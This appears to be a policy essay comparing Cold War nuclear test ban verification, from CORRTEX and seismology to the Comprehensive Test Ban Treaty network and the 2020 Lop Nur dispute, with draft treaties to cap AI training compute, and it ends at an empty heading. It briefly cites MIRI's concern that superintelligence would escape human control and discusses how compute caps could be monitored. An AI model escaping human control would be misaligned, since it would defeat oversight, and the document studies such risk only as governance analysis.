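CORRTEX used a cable only metres from the explosion, so its readings, unlike those of distant seismometers, did not depend on the temperature of the rock deep below. It could therefore provide independent yields for calibrating the seismic formula. The office suggested using it for that purpose on a few tests and then relying on seismology, which would not require foreign crews at every large explosion. The administration wanted to use it on every Soviet test above 50 kilotons.

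### The Joint Verification Experiment

Formal negotiations on testing opened in November 1987, and the first task was to improve verification of the threshold treaty. To try out the methods, the two governments held a Joint Verification Experiment in 1988. They exploded one device in Nevada on 17 August and another in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Scientists from both countries measured each test with their own on-site equipment.

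The first result embarrassed the Americans because CORRTEX put the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, according to a Washington Post report cited by Van der Vink and Paine. The State Department said the test had complied with the treaty, and the American ambassador to the talks, Paul Robinson, said its yield was "clearly below" the threshold. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers, the kind Washington considered unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield.

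The American explanation was reasonable. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 155 kilotons is compatible with a true yield from about 119 to 202 kilotons. American officials also knew more about their own device than they could learn from the cable. But the same reasoning applied to Soviet tests with readings slightly above 150 kilotons. If a country tests close to the limit, any method with some error will occasionally give a reading above the limit for a legal test.

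One explosion could not show which method was more accurate. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests in Kazakhstan, and a seismic station in Norway had recorded Lg waves from four of the more recent ones. The yields estimated from those waves all agreed with the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. This supported the case for seismology, though it covered only four tests and the published yields came from the Soviet Union. The American government had more data from the joint experiment and from five past Soviet tests, but declined to publish them.

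### Who decides what accuracy is enough

Better measurements could settle how powerful a test had been, but deciding how accurate they needed to be was a value judgement, of the kind the Office of Technology Assessment had in mind when it asked how thin the ice on a river must be. Livermore's *Decision framework for evaluating compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* accepts much of this. Among the things for a decision maker to weigh, it lists the value of responding correctly to the evidence and the harm of responding wrongly.

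The threshold treaty is a good test of the claim that this judgement is political. If the judgement depended only on accuracy, American confidence in verification should have grown as seismology improved. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty in yield estimates, equivalent to a factor of about 2.5 under the stricter statistical convention of the 1980s. They reasoned that monitors would notice a sustained programme of illegal tests, and that a single undetected test would bring little military advantage.

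By 1987 seismologists could estimate a test's yield to within a factor of about 1.5, yet the Reagan administration considered seismic verification inadequate. It now wanted a factor of 1.3, the accuracy it claimed for CORRTEX, its preferred method. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that many people thought the administration had chosen this standard to fit CORRTEX. Parties to a compute cap would also have to decide how much error to accept in estimates of a training run's size, and they would be wise to decide before a disputed run gives each side a reason to prefer a particular answer.

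The administration had a political reason to be demanding about verification. Its stated policy was that the United States would need to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence. According to *Low Threshold Test Ban* (1987), the most prominent arguments against a complete ban had been about verification for more than two decades. Admitting that seismology worked well at 150 kilotons would have weakened those arguments.

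CORRTEX posed no such problem, because it works only when the testing country announces a test in advance and lets a crew drill beside it. It cannot detect a secret explosion, so it would be almost useless for policing a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior post at the Defense Department, wrote in September 1988 that some officials liked this limitation because they thought that the more time negotiators spent on CORRTEX, the easier it would be to resist demands for a complete ban. Gaffney himself opposed such a ban, so he had no obvious reason to invent a story that discredited its opponents.

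The administration also passed up chances to improve the seismic evidence. In 1986 the Soviet Union allowed the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, to set up three seismic stations near its test site in Kazakhstan. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 more in the Soviet Union. Moscow seemed willing, but the White House rejected the idea. That year Barker complained to the Senate that seismologists had "no hard data" on which to base their estimates of Soviet yields.

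Moscow also had political reasons to go along with CORRTEX. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that his government had done so to avoid offending Washington while the two countries were negotiating cuts in other weapons. Soviet weapon scientists welcomed the proposal, and Van der Vink and Paine suspect they saw it as a way to delay a complete ban.

Politics explains only part of the dispute. Barker's argument about smaller warheads was a legitimate reason to demand more accuracy than in 1974, though people could disagree about how much more. Whether a particular test exceeded 150 kilotons was also a question of fact, and the official answer gradually changed with the evidence. The government raised its bias correction several times as scientific panels reviewed new data. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the charge of "likely" violations and told Congress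 only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

Van der Vink and Paine call the dispute "largely spurious" and blame a conflict of interest, since the agencies that judged whether a treaty was verifiable also opposed further limits on testing. They are persuasive about the motives of some officials. But until someone measured a Soviet test independently, estimates of the seismic bias relied on indirect evidence, and it was reasonable to want to check them. The evidence did not, however, justify calling violations likely before then.

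### Ratification

Bush and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a new verification protocol on 1 June 1990. If one side planned a test above 50 kilotons, the other could measure it on site with a cable and record it at three designated seismic stations in the testing country. For tests above 35 kilotons, the other side could send inspectors to examine the hole and the surrounding rock. The protocol therefore combined the cable and seismic methods, which the two camps had spent years presenting as rivals.

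The Senate consented unanimously on 25 September. Party leaders had agreed beforehand to allow no amendments. The resolution endorsed both continued testing and negotiations towards a complete ban. The administration said it would not consider further limits until the new arrangements had operated for some time, without specifying how long.

The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on Novaya Zemlya on 24 October, before the treaty entered into force that December. The United States therefore never used its new right to measure a Soviet explosion.

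## From partial limits to a comprehensive ban

The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992. In 1996, the United States and Russia signed a treaty that bans nuclear explosions of any size. People still disagree about whether the two partial treaties helped bring about the ban or delayed it. The answer depends partly on how far below 150 kilotons monitors could have policed a limit.

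### How low a limit monitors could police

In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could identify an ordinary underground explosion of about one kiloton. A treaty limit had to be higher, because a state that meant to cheat would try to disguise its tests. The office therefore considered how small an explosion monitors could identify with high confidence even if the tester did its best to hide it.

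| Yield of the test | Plausible ways to hide it | What monitors would need |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 kilotons | None | Stations outside the country and other national technical means |
| Between 1–2 and 10 kilotons | Decoupling in a large salt cavity | Stations throughout the country, rules for industrial blasts and strict limits on testing |
| Below 1–2 kilotons | Decoupling in salt, granite or loose sediment | Better methods of identification than existed in 1988 |

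Decoupling largely explains where these lines fall. The cavity's volume must grow in proportion to the yield, so fully muffling ten kilotons would take a radius of about 43 metres, compared with 20 metres for one kiloton. The office did not believe anyone could secretly build a cavity that large and strong. A cavity for a few kilotons looked feasible in salt, though difficult and expensive, and one for a kiloton or less looked feasible in several kinds of rock.

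A muffled test is hard to identify because it resembles an industrial blast. At low frequencies, a five-kiloton test in a perfect cavity could produce the same signal as an ordinary explosion of about 70 tonnes, and mines and quarries routinely set off blasts of that size. Miners usually fire charges in sequence, about a fifth of a second apart, which can leave a recognisable pattern. But a blast without this pattern may still be industrial. A treaty could reduce the problem by requiring notice of large blasts and allowing inspectors to visit.

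Stations inside the country would help mainly because they can record a small explosion's high-frequency waves, which may not reach distant stations. Setting off the explosion in a cavity weakens these waves by a factor of only about 7 to 10, compared with up to 70 for low-frequency waves. High-frequency waves also make it harder to hide a test behind an earthquake. In one Norwegian recording, the low-frequency waves showed only a large Soviet earthquake, but a high-frequency filter revealed a half-kiloton Soviet test about a minute later.

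Most experts thought that a good monitoring network inside the Soviet Union, with the right treaty rules, would be enough to verify a limit of around five kilotons, though individual opinions ranged from one to ten. The two governments could therefore have lowered the limit to a fifteenth of its level, and perhaps a thirtieth, before reaching yields that were very hard to monitor. Under a complete ban, some tests would always be too small to identify reliably, but the office thought a government could reasonably accept the ban if its benefits outweighed whatever a cheater might learn from those tests.

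### Whether to ratify the 1974 treaty first

President Carter preferred to go straight to a complete ban, and withdrew the 1974 treaty and its companion on peaceful explosions from the Senate. Van der Vink and Paine explain that supporters of a complete ban saw ratification as a risk, because a determined minority of senators could have demanded conditions that made a complete ban impossible for years. American, Soviet and British delegations negotiated from 1977 to 1980 and agreed in principle on seismic stations inside one another's territory, but did not finish a treaty. Opposition from the American weapons laboratories and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan hurt the talks.

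The Reagan and Bush administrations reversed the order, calling ratification of the 1974 treaty an essential step before considering further limits. They then spent most of the 1980s on the dispute over Soviet yields. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the administrations had a reason not to hurry, since ratification early in the decade would have turned attention to the next step. Neither camp had much interest in ratifying the treaty quickly, because Carter's side had feared it would block a complete ban and opponents of a complete ban feared it would lead to one.

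In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. Reagan declined, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after 19 months. The halt reduced Soviet testing less than its length suggests. Van der Vink and Paine count 61 Soviet explosions and 62 American ones from 1984 to 1987.

The moratorium did allow scientific cooperation. The Natural Resources Defense Council set up three seismic stations near the Kazakhstan test site under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which also provided for chemical explosions of known size to calibrate seismic measurements in the area. One station clearly recorded a ten-tonne explosion from 255 kilometres away, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at the same time. Seismologists still disagreed about how well results from one region would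 apply to the whole Soviet Union. But the Soviet government had let foreign scientists run instruments near a nuclear test site, which it would hardly have considered in 1963.

### How the superpowers stopped

In 1989 two Soviet underground tests accidentally released radioactive material into the air. A public movement in Kazakhstan demanded the closure of the test site, and one of its leaders won a seat in the Soviet parliament. In early 1990 Moscow announced that it would move testing to Novaya Zemlya over three years. Boris Yeltsin, soon to lead the Russian republic, opposed testing there too. The one test that followed, in October 1990, consisted of eight charges with a combined yield of 70 kilotons (Comănescu, 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global. Rusia amenință cu un răspuns proporțional*).

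Kazakhstan closed the Semipalatinsk test site in August 1991, and that October Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium on nuclear testing. Yeltsin continued it after the Soviet Union broke up, although in February 1992 he quietly ordered preparations for two to four tests in case the moratorium ended. France suspended its own tests in April 1992.

In July 1992 President Bush tried to avert a stricter law from Congress by promising no more than six tests a year, all for the safety and reliability of existing weapons. In September Congress passed the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment, which halted American tests until 1 July 1993. After that date, the amendment allowed at most 15 tests before the end of 1996, mostly to improve safety, and none afterwards unless another country was still testing. President Clinton extended the halt in 1993, and the United States never held any of the 15 tests.

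Both superpowers had stopped testing before negotiations on a complete ban opened in Geneva in January 1994. China, however, continued testing until July 1996, and France resumed in 1995 for a final series that ended in January 1996.

### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and its network

The Geneva conference could adopt a treaty only by consensus, and India refused to consent. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that the talks ended without agreement on 9 August 1996. Supporters therefore took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. Clinton signed it two weeks later with the pen Kennedy had used for the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

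The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty forbids every nuclear explosion, including peaceful ones, in any environment, but it does not define a nuclear explosion. In Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball says that the five long-established nuclear powers all understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. Experiments that do not produce one remain legal, so weapon designers can still do some work under a complete ban.

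The treaty provides for a monitoring network of 337 facilities:

- 170 seismic stations, mainly for underground explosions
- 11 hydroacoustic stations, which listen for sound in the oceans
- 60 infrasound stations, which record very low-frequency sound in the air
- 80 stations that collect radioactive particles or gases, and 16 laboratories to analyse samples

The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which shares the data and its analysis with member states. Governments still judge for themselves whether another state has cheated. By February 2026, 307 of the facilities had passed certification, according to the organisation preparing to run the treaty (CTBTO, 2026). Khrushchev offered to host three unmanned stations in 1962, and Russia now hosts 32 facilities, as the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, told Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к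 ядерным испытаниям»*.

The seismic part of the system rests on two decades of joint work. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts with members from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries. The group, which did not negotiate a treaty, worked out how countries could pool readings from their national stations and tested its plans in three large trials. In 1984, countries mainly exchanged measurements taken from their recordings, such as the arrival times and strengths of waves. In 1991, they also exchanged the recordings themselves. In the last trial, which began in 1995, a prototype data centre near Washington processed data continuously. Negotiators could therefore adopt a design that seismologists had already tested.

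The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, without the annual quota that had divided the negotiators in 1963. Any member state may request one, and it goes ahead if at least 30 of the executive council's 51 members approve. Inspectors may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that about 250 experts rehearsed such an inspection in the Namibian desert in November 2026, the third large exercise of its kind.

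Real inspections cannot happen yet, because the treaty is not in force. All 44 states that an annex lists as having nuclear technology must ratify it first, so each has a veto. By late 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, most recently Tonga on 7 July, but nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999.

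Even so, testing has nearly stopped. Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests in the half-century before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen in the three decades since. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

### The dispute over 22 June 2020

The halt has looked less secure since October 2025, when President Trump directed the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was not clear what he meant. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and that some people took the order to be about missiles.

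On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting nuclear explosive tests and preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. He said one had taken place on 22 June 2020 and that China used decoupling to hide such activity, according to Michigan Public (2026). China called the charges "outright lies". American officials had voiced suspicions about China's Lop Nur test site in 2019 and 2020, but PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* calls DiNanno's accusations the most far-reaching the US has made since 1996.

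The public evidence comes largely from a seismic station in Kazakhstan. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said its data showed a magnitude 2.75 event that was almost certainly "a singular explosion" (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). Floyd, however, said on 6 February that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. On 17 February he added that it had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The coordinates he gave are about 60 kilometres from each other, although estimated locations for such weak events can be very inaccurate.

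Floyd said the network can identify events consistent with nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes or more. Both events were far below that level, so the data could not establish what had caused them. He had made a stronger claim in October 2025, when he said in a statement (CTBTO, 2025) that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet".

The 500-tonne figure needs qualification because a muffled test can have a much larger yield than its signal suggests. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a large cavity could have hidden an explosion of hundreds of tonnes, or even a kiloton. That would not have been easy, since a 2012 National Academy of Sciences study, quoted in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, found that cavities in hard rock like that at Lop Nur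 reduce the apparent yield by a factor of only 20 to 40. A tester also could not be sure in advance how well the cavity would work.

Such a test could still be worth conducting. The same study judged that explosions below 100 tonnes could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, and that those between 100 tonnes and a kiloton could help designers improve the implosion that sets off a weapon.

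Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies also examined satellite images and found no unusual activity at Lop Nur and no conclusive evidence of an explosion. Yeaw would not tell reporters whether the United States had other intelligence. The American charge is possible but unproven on the public evidence. The case falls in the range where the Office of Technology Assessment found in 1988 that monitors could not reliably tell a muffled test from other events.

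Yeaw says that a treaty whose monitors miss useful tests becomes "basically a fig leaf", but Floyd says that the treaty provides for inspections and other procedures in such cases, and that governments should bring it into force so they can use them. Kimball suggests that, in the meantime, the nuclear powers agree on voluntary measures to show what they are doing at their old test sites.

DiNanno told the Senate in March that the government had made no decision about a testing programme. He said there had been no talks about atmospheric tests, but did not rule out underground ones (Newsmax, *State Dept*, 2026). That autumn the United States set off conventional explosives in an underground cavity to learn how to recognise muffled tests (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). In September Russia's foreign ministry said it was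 keeping its moratorium (AiF, *МИД*, 2026). But Moscow says it would respond in kind to an American test, and in November a senior Russian diplomat called it "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing.

### Steps towards a full ban, or substitutes for one

People who see the partial treaties as steps toward a comprehensive ban can point to how much foreign access Moscow came to accept. In 1963 it refused to allow more than three inspections a year, but in 1990 it granted a right to measure its larger tests on site. By the start of the 1994 negotiations, it no longer treated inspection as espionage.

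The partial treaties contributed less to the methods that a full ban needed. The Group of Scientific Experts worked with a complete ban in mind, the stations in Kazakhstan came from a private agreement during a moratorium, and CORRTEX could not detect secret tests. The two treaties probably did more to accustom governments to intrusive checks than to improve their ability to find small explosions.

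The case that the partial treaties substituted for a full ban rests mostly on politics. The 1963 treaty removed the fallout that had alarmed the public, and the two superpowers then tested underground for more than 25 years. When Soviet tests leaked in 1989, protests helped close a major test site within about two years, which suggests that visible contamination could still mobilize the public. But pressure for a full ban had continued in the meantime. The Office of Technology Assessment noted in 1988 that public interest remained strong and that Congress considered proposals for further limits every year.

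The 1963 treaty also probably did not displace a better one. The talks on a complete ban had already failed over inspections, so the realistic alternative that summer was no treaty. The partial treaty may have made governments less eager to try again, but nobody can show that they would otherwise have succeeded.

The 1974 treaty is easier to blame for delay. It gave two administrations an official reason to postpone talks on a complete ban until they had settled how to verify the treaty's 150-kiloton limit, which was already in effect. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the main obstacle was these administrations' unwillingness to consider ending the development of weapons that needed testing. If that is right, the administrations would have resisted a complete ban even without the treaty. They could have argued that very small tests were hard to identify, which was a better argument than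 the one about verifying the 150-kiloton limit. The treaty made delay easier to defend but probably did not cause most of it.

The end of the Cold War explains the timing of the full ban better than either treaty does. Within about two years, protest in Kazakhstan, the collapse of the Soviet Union and a vote in Congress had stopped the two largest test programmes. If a compute cap is presented as a first step, the next step might likewise take a long time to follow, unless the parties have reasons beyond the cap itself to go further.

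Decades of permitted testing also affected which countries could accept a full ban. The United States had carried out more than half of all the world's tests and could still use their results after it stopped. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. The ban was less attractive to countries that had tested little. India had carried out only one test when it blocked the treaty in Geneva, objecting that the text set no deadline for the established nuclear powers to give up their arsenals.

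## Proposals to cap large AI training runs

So far, researchers rather than governments have drafted the treaties that would cap training compute. One of the most detailed drafts is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, would escape human control and could cause human extinction. Their agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, but let people keep using existing AI.

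### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly three times the training compute of GPT-3. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must report its plans in advance, submit the training code and give supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then both approve the run in writing. Runs below 10²² need no permission.

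A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which the draft defines to include any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many have open weights, so nobody can stop people from using them, but a limit on post-training could stop developers from changing them much. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a single post-training run could use at most 2.5 percent of that. The draft restricts what developers can do with models they finish before the deadline, whereas the 1974 treaty let weapon designers make full use of their earlier tests. Developers would still have a reason to rush training before the deadline, because they could keep running the models they had finished.

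The MIRI draft counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so switching to less precise 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster, does not reduce the total. Its definition of a training run does not settle whether several runs on the same model count toward the same total. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty dealt with a similar problem by treating explosions in quick succession as a group. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could at least refuse a suspicious series of runs, since every run above 10²² operations needs their approval.

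In a separate post explaining the numbers, MIRI's researchers say they would rather limit what a model can do, but developers learn what it can do only after training it, which may be too late. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to build superintelligence. Scaling laws are formulas that relate training compute to how well a model predicts text. But developers can't tell from a prediction score when a model becomes dangerous, and the formulas hold only if training methods and data stay the same.

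MIRI therefore calls the 10²⁴ limit a gamble that this much compute is too little to build superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. The limit also leaves a margin for algorithms to become more efficient during the one or two years MIRI expects an agreement to take. The 10²² threshold is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

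Nixon and Brezhnev chose a 150-kiloton limit that left room for their weapons programmes and was several times higher than monitors needed. MIRI's proposed cap, by contrast, is below the size of the training runs leading developers were already doing in 2025, and MIRI gave little weight to whether outsiders could easily check it. Scher and colleagues find a closer precedent in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

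The head of the agreement's technical body could also change the thresholds immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a council, initially consisting of the United States and China, agreed to keep it. The 150-kiloton limit has no such procedure, and it stayed the same while missile accuracy and warhead design changed.

### Exceptions and limits on research

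The technical body could allow exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that its head considered safe. Some of the exempted runs could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. Either the United States or China could veto an exception.

An exception based on purpose is hard to enforce. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty avoided the problem by classifying explosions by location. That would not help with AI, because a medical model and a general-purpose one can be trained in the same building. Inspectors would have to judge a model's purpose from its code, its data and copies saved during training, all of which the draft lets them examine.

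The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let developers build more capable models without exceeding the cap. The restrictions cover more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or only monitored. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. Runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so inspectors who found an unfamiliar method would have evidence of prohibited research.

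To enforce these limits, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But they concede that a small group using ordinary computers to work on an alternative to current methods would be harder to notice.

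Neither test ban restricted research as the draft by Scher and colleagues would. Kennedy promised the Senate that he would maintain the weapons laboratories, whose designers later learned to extrapolate from smaller tests. Scher and colleagues want to prevent the equivalent in AI. This makes their draft more likely to hold back capabilities than a compute cap alone, but also much more intrusive than either test ban.

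The proposed agreement is also stricter than the 1963 treaty with countries that do not join. The 1963 treaty kept fallout down even though France and China stayed out. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, a single outsider could defeat the AI agreement's purpose. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They would deny non-members AI chips and chip-making equipment, and would let members go beyond sanctions if necessary to disrupt a dangerous project. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version from If Anyone Builds It, explicitly allows cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort.

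### What the draft takes from the test bans

Scher and colleagues list historical precedents for each part of their proposed agreement. They caution that a precedent shows governments can adopt a measure, not that the measure will work.

Supporters of a cap cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty in favor of numerical limits, which they say prevent disputes over vaguer wording. The treaty's 150-kiloton limit did prevent arguments over what counted as a large test, but the United States and the Soviet Union still had a long dispute over whether Soviet tests had exceeded it. A limit in FLOP could lead to a similar dispute over whether training runs had exceeded it.

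The draft's notes also fairly describe the treaty as having at least somewhat hindered the development of larger warheads for destroying cities.

Scher and colleagues describe how governments could bring chips under supervision in stages. For example, they could start with data centres of more than 100,000 chips in the first 10 days, then spend 30 days on those with more than 10,000, and so on. Scher and colleagues compare this to the 1963 test ban treaty, which left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. The next stage in their example follows within weeks, but it took another 33 years for a treaty banning underground tests of every size to open for signature.

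### Other designs

Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) proposes the same upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, with one exception for a secure international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.) Developers working between that limit and a lower "danger threshold" would have to give a regulator positive evidence that the risks were acceptable. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty sets the lower threshold at 10²¹ FLOP.

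The proposed treaty bans possessing and using AI systems above the upper limit as well as developing them, so it resembles a ban on weapons more than a ban on tests. Read literally, it would outlaw dozens of existing models, some of which anyone can download. It defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, which leaves unclear how to count the less precise arithmetic common in AI training. A conference would review the limit at least once a year. The withdrawal clause uses the same "extraordinary events" formula as the 1963 test ban treaty but requires six months' notice instead of three.

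Other proposals set different limits. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a proposal by Bilge would reserve development above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban it above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP until adequate safety measures existed. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a ban above an "unacceptable" level of risk but do not specify that level in FLOP.

Mark Daley, writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, considers an agreement that would not cap the size of training runs. The United States and China would each have to declare any run above a certain size before it began and let the other monitor it. Daley does not specify the size that would trigger a declaration. AI companies and data centre operators would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access if it found a discrepancy. The two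 governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

Applied to nuclear testing, Daley's idea would have required each superpower to announce its large tests and let the other measure them, but it would not have limited tests to 150 kilotons. He accepts that such warning is "a weaker bargain" than a cap, but it could make surprises less damaging for both sides while they continued to compete. Warning alone would not stop a dangerous training run that a government wanted to continue.

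| Proposal | Rule above the lower threshold | Rule above the upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP: advance approval and monitoring | 10²⁴ FLOP: ban, with exceptions for approved uses |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ FLOP: developer must satisfy a regulator | 10²⁴ FLOP: ban, except for one international consortium |
| Bilge | 10²³ FLOP: only a joint international laboratory | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP: ban until adequate safety measures exist |
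| Daley | Size not specified: declaration and monitoring | None |

The designs also differ over who decides. Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China a veto over almost every decision. If Anyone Builds It proposes an international agency with a 15-member council, which would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and usually decide by majority. If the agency neither responded to a proposed run nor asked for more time within 30 days, the developer could go ahead. The agency could carry out up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, with 24 hours' notice, if a majority of the council agreed. In the 1963 test ban talks, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether to allow three or seven inspections a year.

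### How long a run takes

Whether outsiders could enforce a cap depends on how many chips a developer needs to exceed it, and for how long. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 9.89 × 10¹⁴. If a real training run achieves 40 percent of that, each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. For 1,000 chips and a limit of 10²⁴, the calculation is

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

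The table gives the result for other numbers of chips and for the draft's other thresholds.

| Number of H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 4 weeks | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

Scher and colleagues assume faster training, with chips using 8-bit arithmetic and running at 50 percent of their maximum speed. Under these assumptions, which they call realistic but optimistic, 16 chips need only about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

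The draft would leave groups of fewer than 16 chips unmonitored, and few individuals own that many. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could reach the lower threshold within weeks but would need years to reach the level at which training is banned. Someone who secretly assembled 1,000 chips could reach that level in a month.

### Checking a run

Inspectors would have to measure what happens in the data centres they know about and find any that a government or company had hidden.

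Both tasks start with an inventory of chips. Under the MIRI draft, every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Each country would submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had overseen its destruction. New chips would be easier to track than old ones because few companies make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds a machine needed to make those processors. However, China is developing its own supply chain, and sales records for chips already in use may be incomplete.

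Governments could search for undeclared data centres by using satellite images and looking for heavy electricity use. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A site with 1,000 chips could exceed the 10²⁴ limit in about a month, so satellites and power data alone could not enforce it. A government would also need sales records, informants and inspections. By contrast, distant seismometers could easily detect any ordinary explosion large enough to break the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests.

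Inspectors at a declared facility could calculate only the maximum compute of a training run from the number of chips and the run's length. A thousand H100s running for 30 days could perform up to 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, but only about 10²⁴ at 40 percent of full speed. To tell a legal run from an illegal one, inspectors would need logs of which jobs ran on which chips and how hard the chips worked, which they could compare with measurements of power, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun a declared job to see whether it matched the operator's account.

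Inspectors would also need to know whether the chips were training a model or only running one (inference). With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips used for inference. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables between chips, which would allow inference but make large training runs impractical. This would stop working if somebody found a good way to train over slow connections, which is one reason the draft restricts research on training with scattered chips.

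A newer method is to record everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how to do this without a processor that both sides trust. The recordings would help to check an operator's account of how it used its chips. The method does not address undeclared chips.

Mechanisms built into the chips could eventually replace many inspectors. A chip might keep a log that reveals tampering, or let an outside authority switch it off if its owner refused a check. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues relied on a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions secure enough to use against a capable state that feared getting caught, and they knew of no significant progress since. Once those versions were developed, manufacturers would have to produce new chips or retrofit old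 ones, which they thought might take one or two years if governments were already tracking the chips. Weaker versions might be ready within months.

In 2026, governments can monitor data centres using satellites, power data and intelligence agencies, and data centre operators can keep logs. The international chip register and inspections with a right of entry are still only proposals, and methods for recording a data centre's traffic are still being researched. Until secure chip mechanisms are ready, Scher and colleagues would keep inspectors on site continuously or have the chips switched off. According to Daley, nobody has shown that monitoring can be done without exposing a state's secrets to a determined rival.

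### Baker's comparison with nuclear verification

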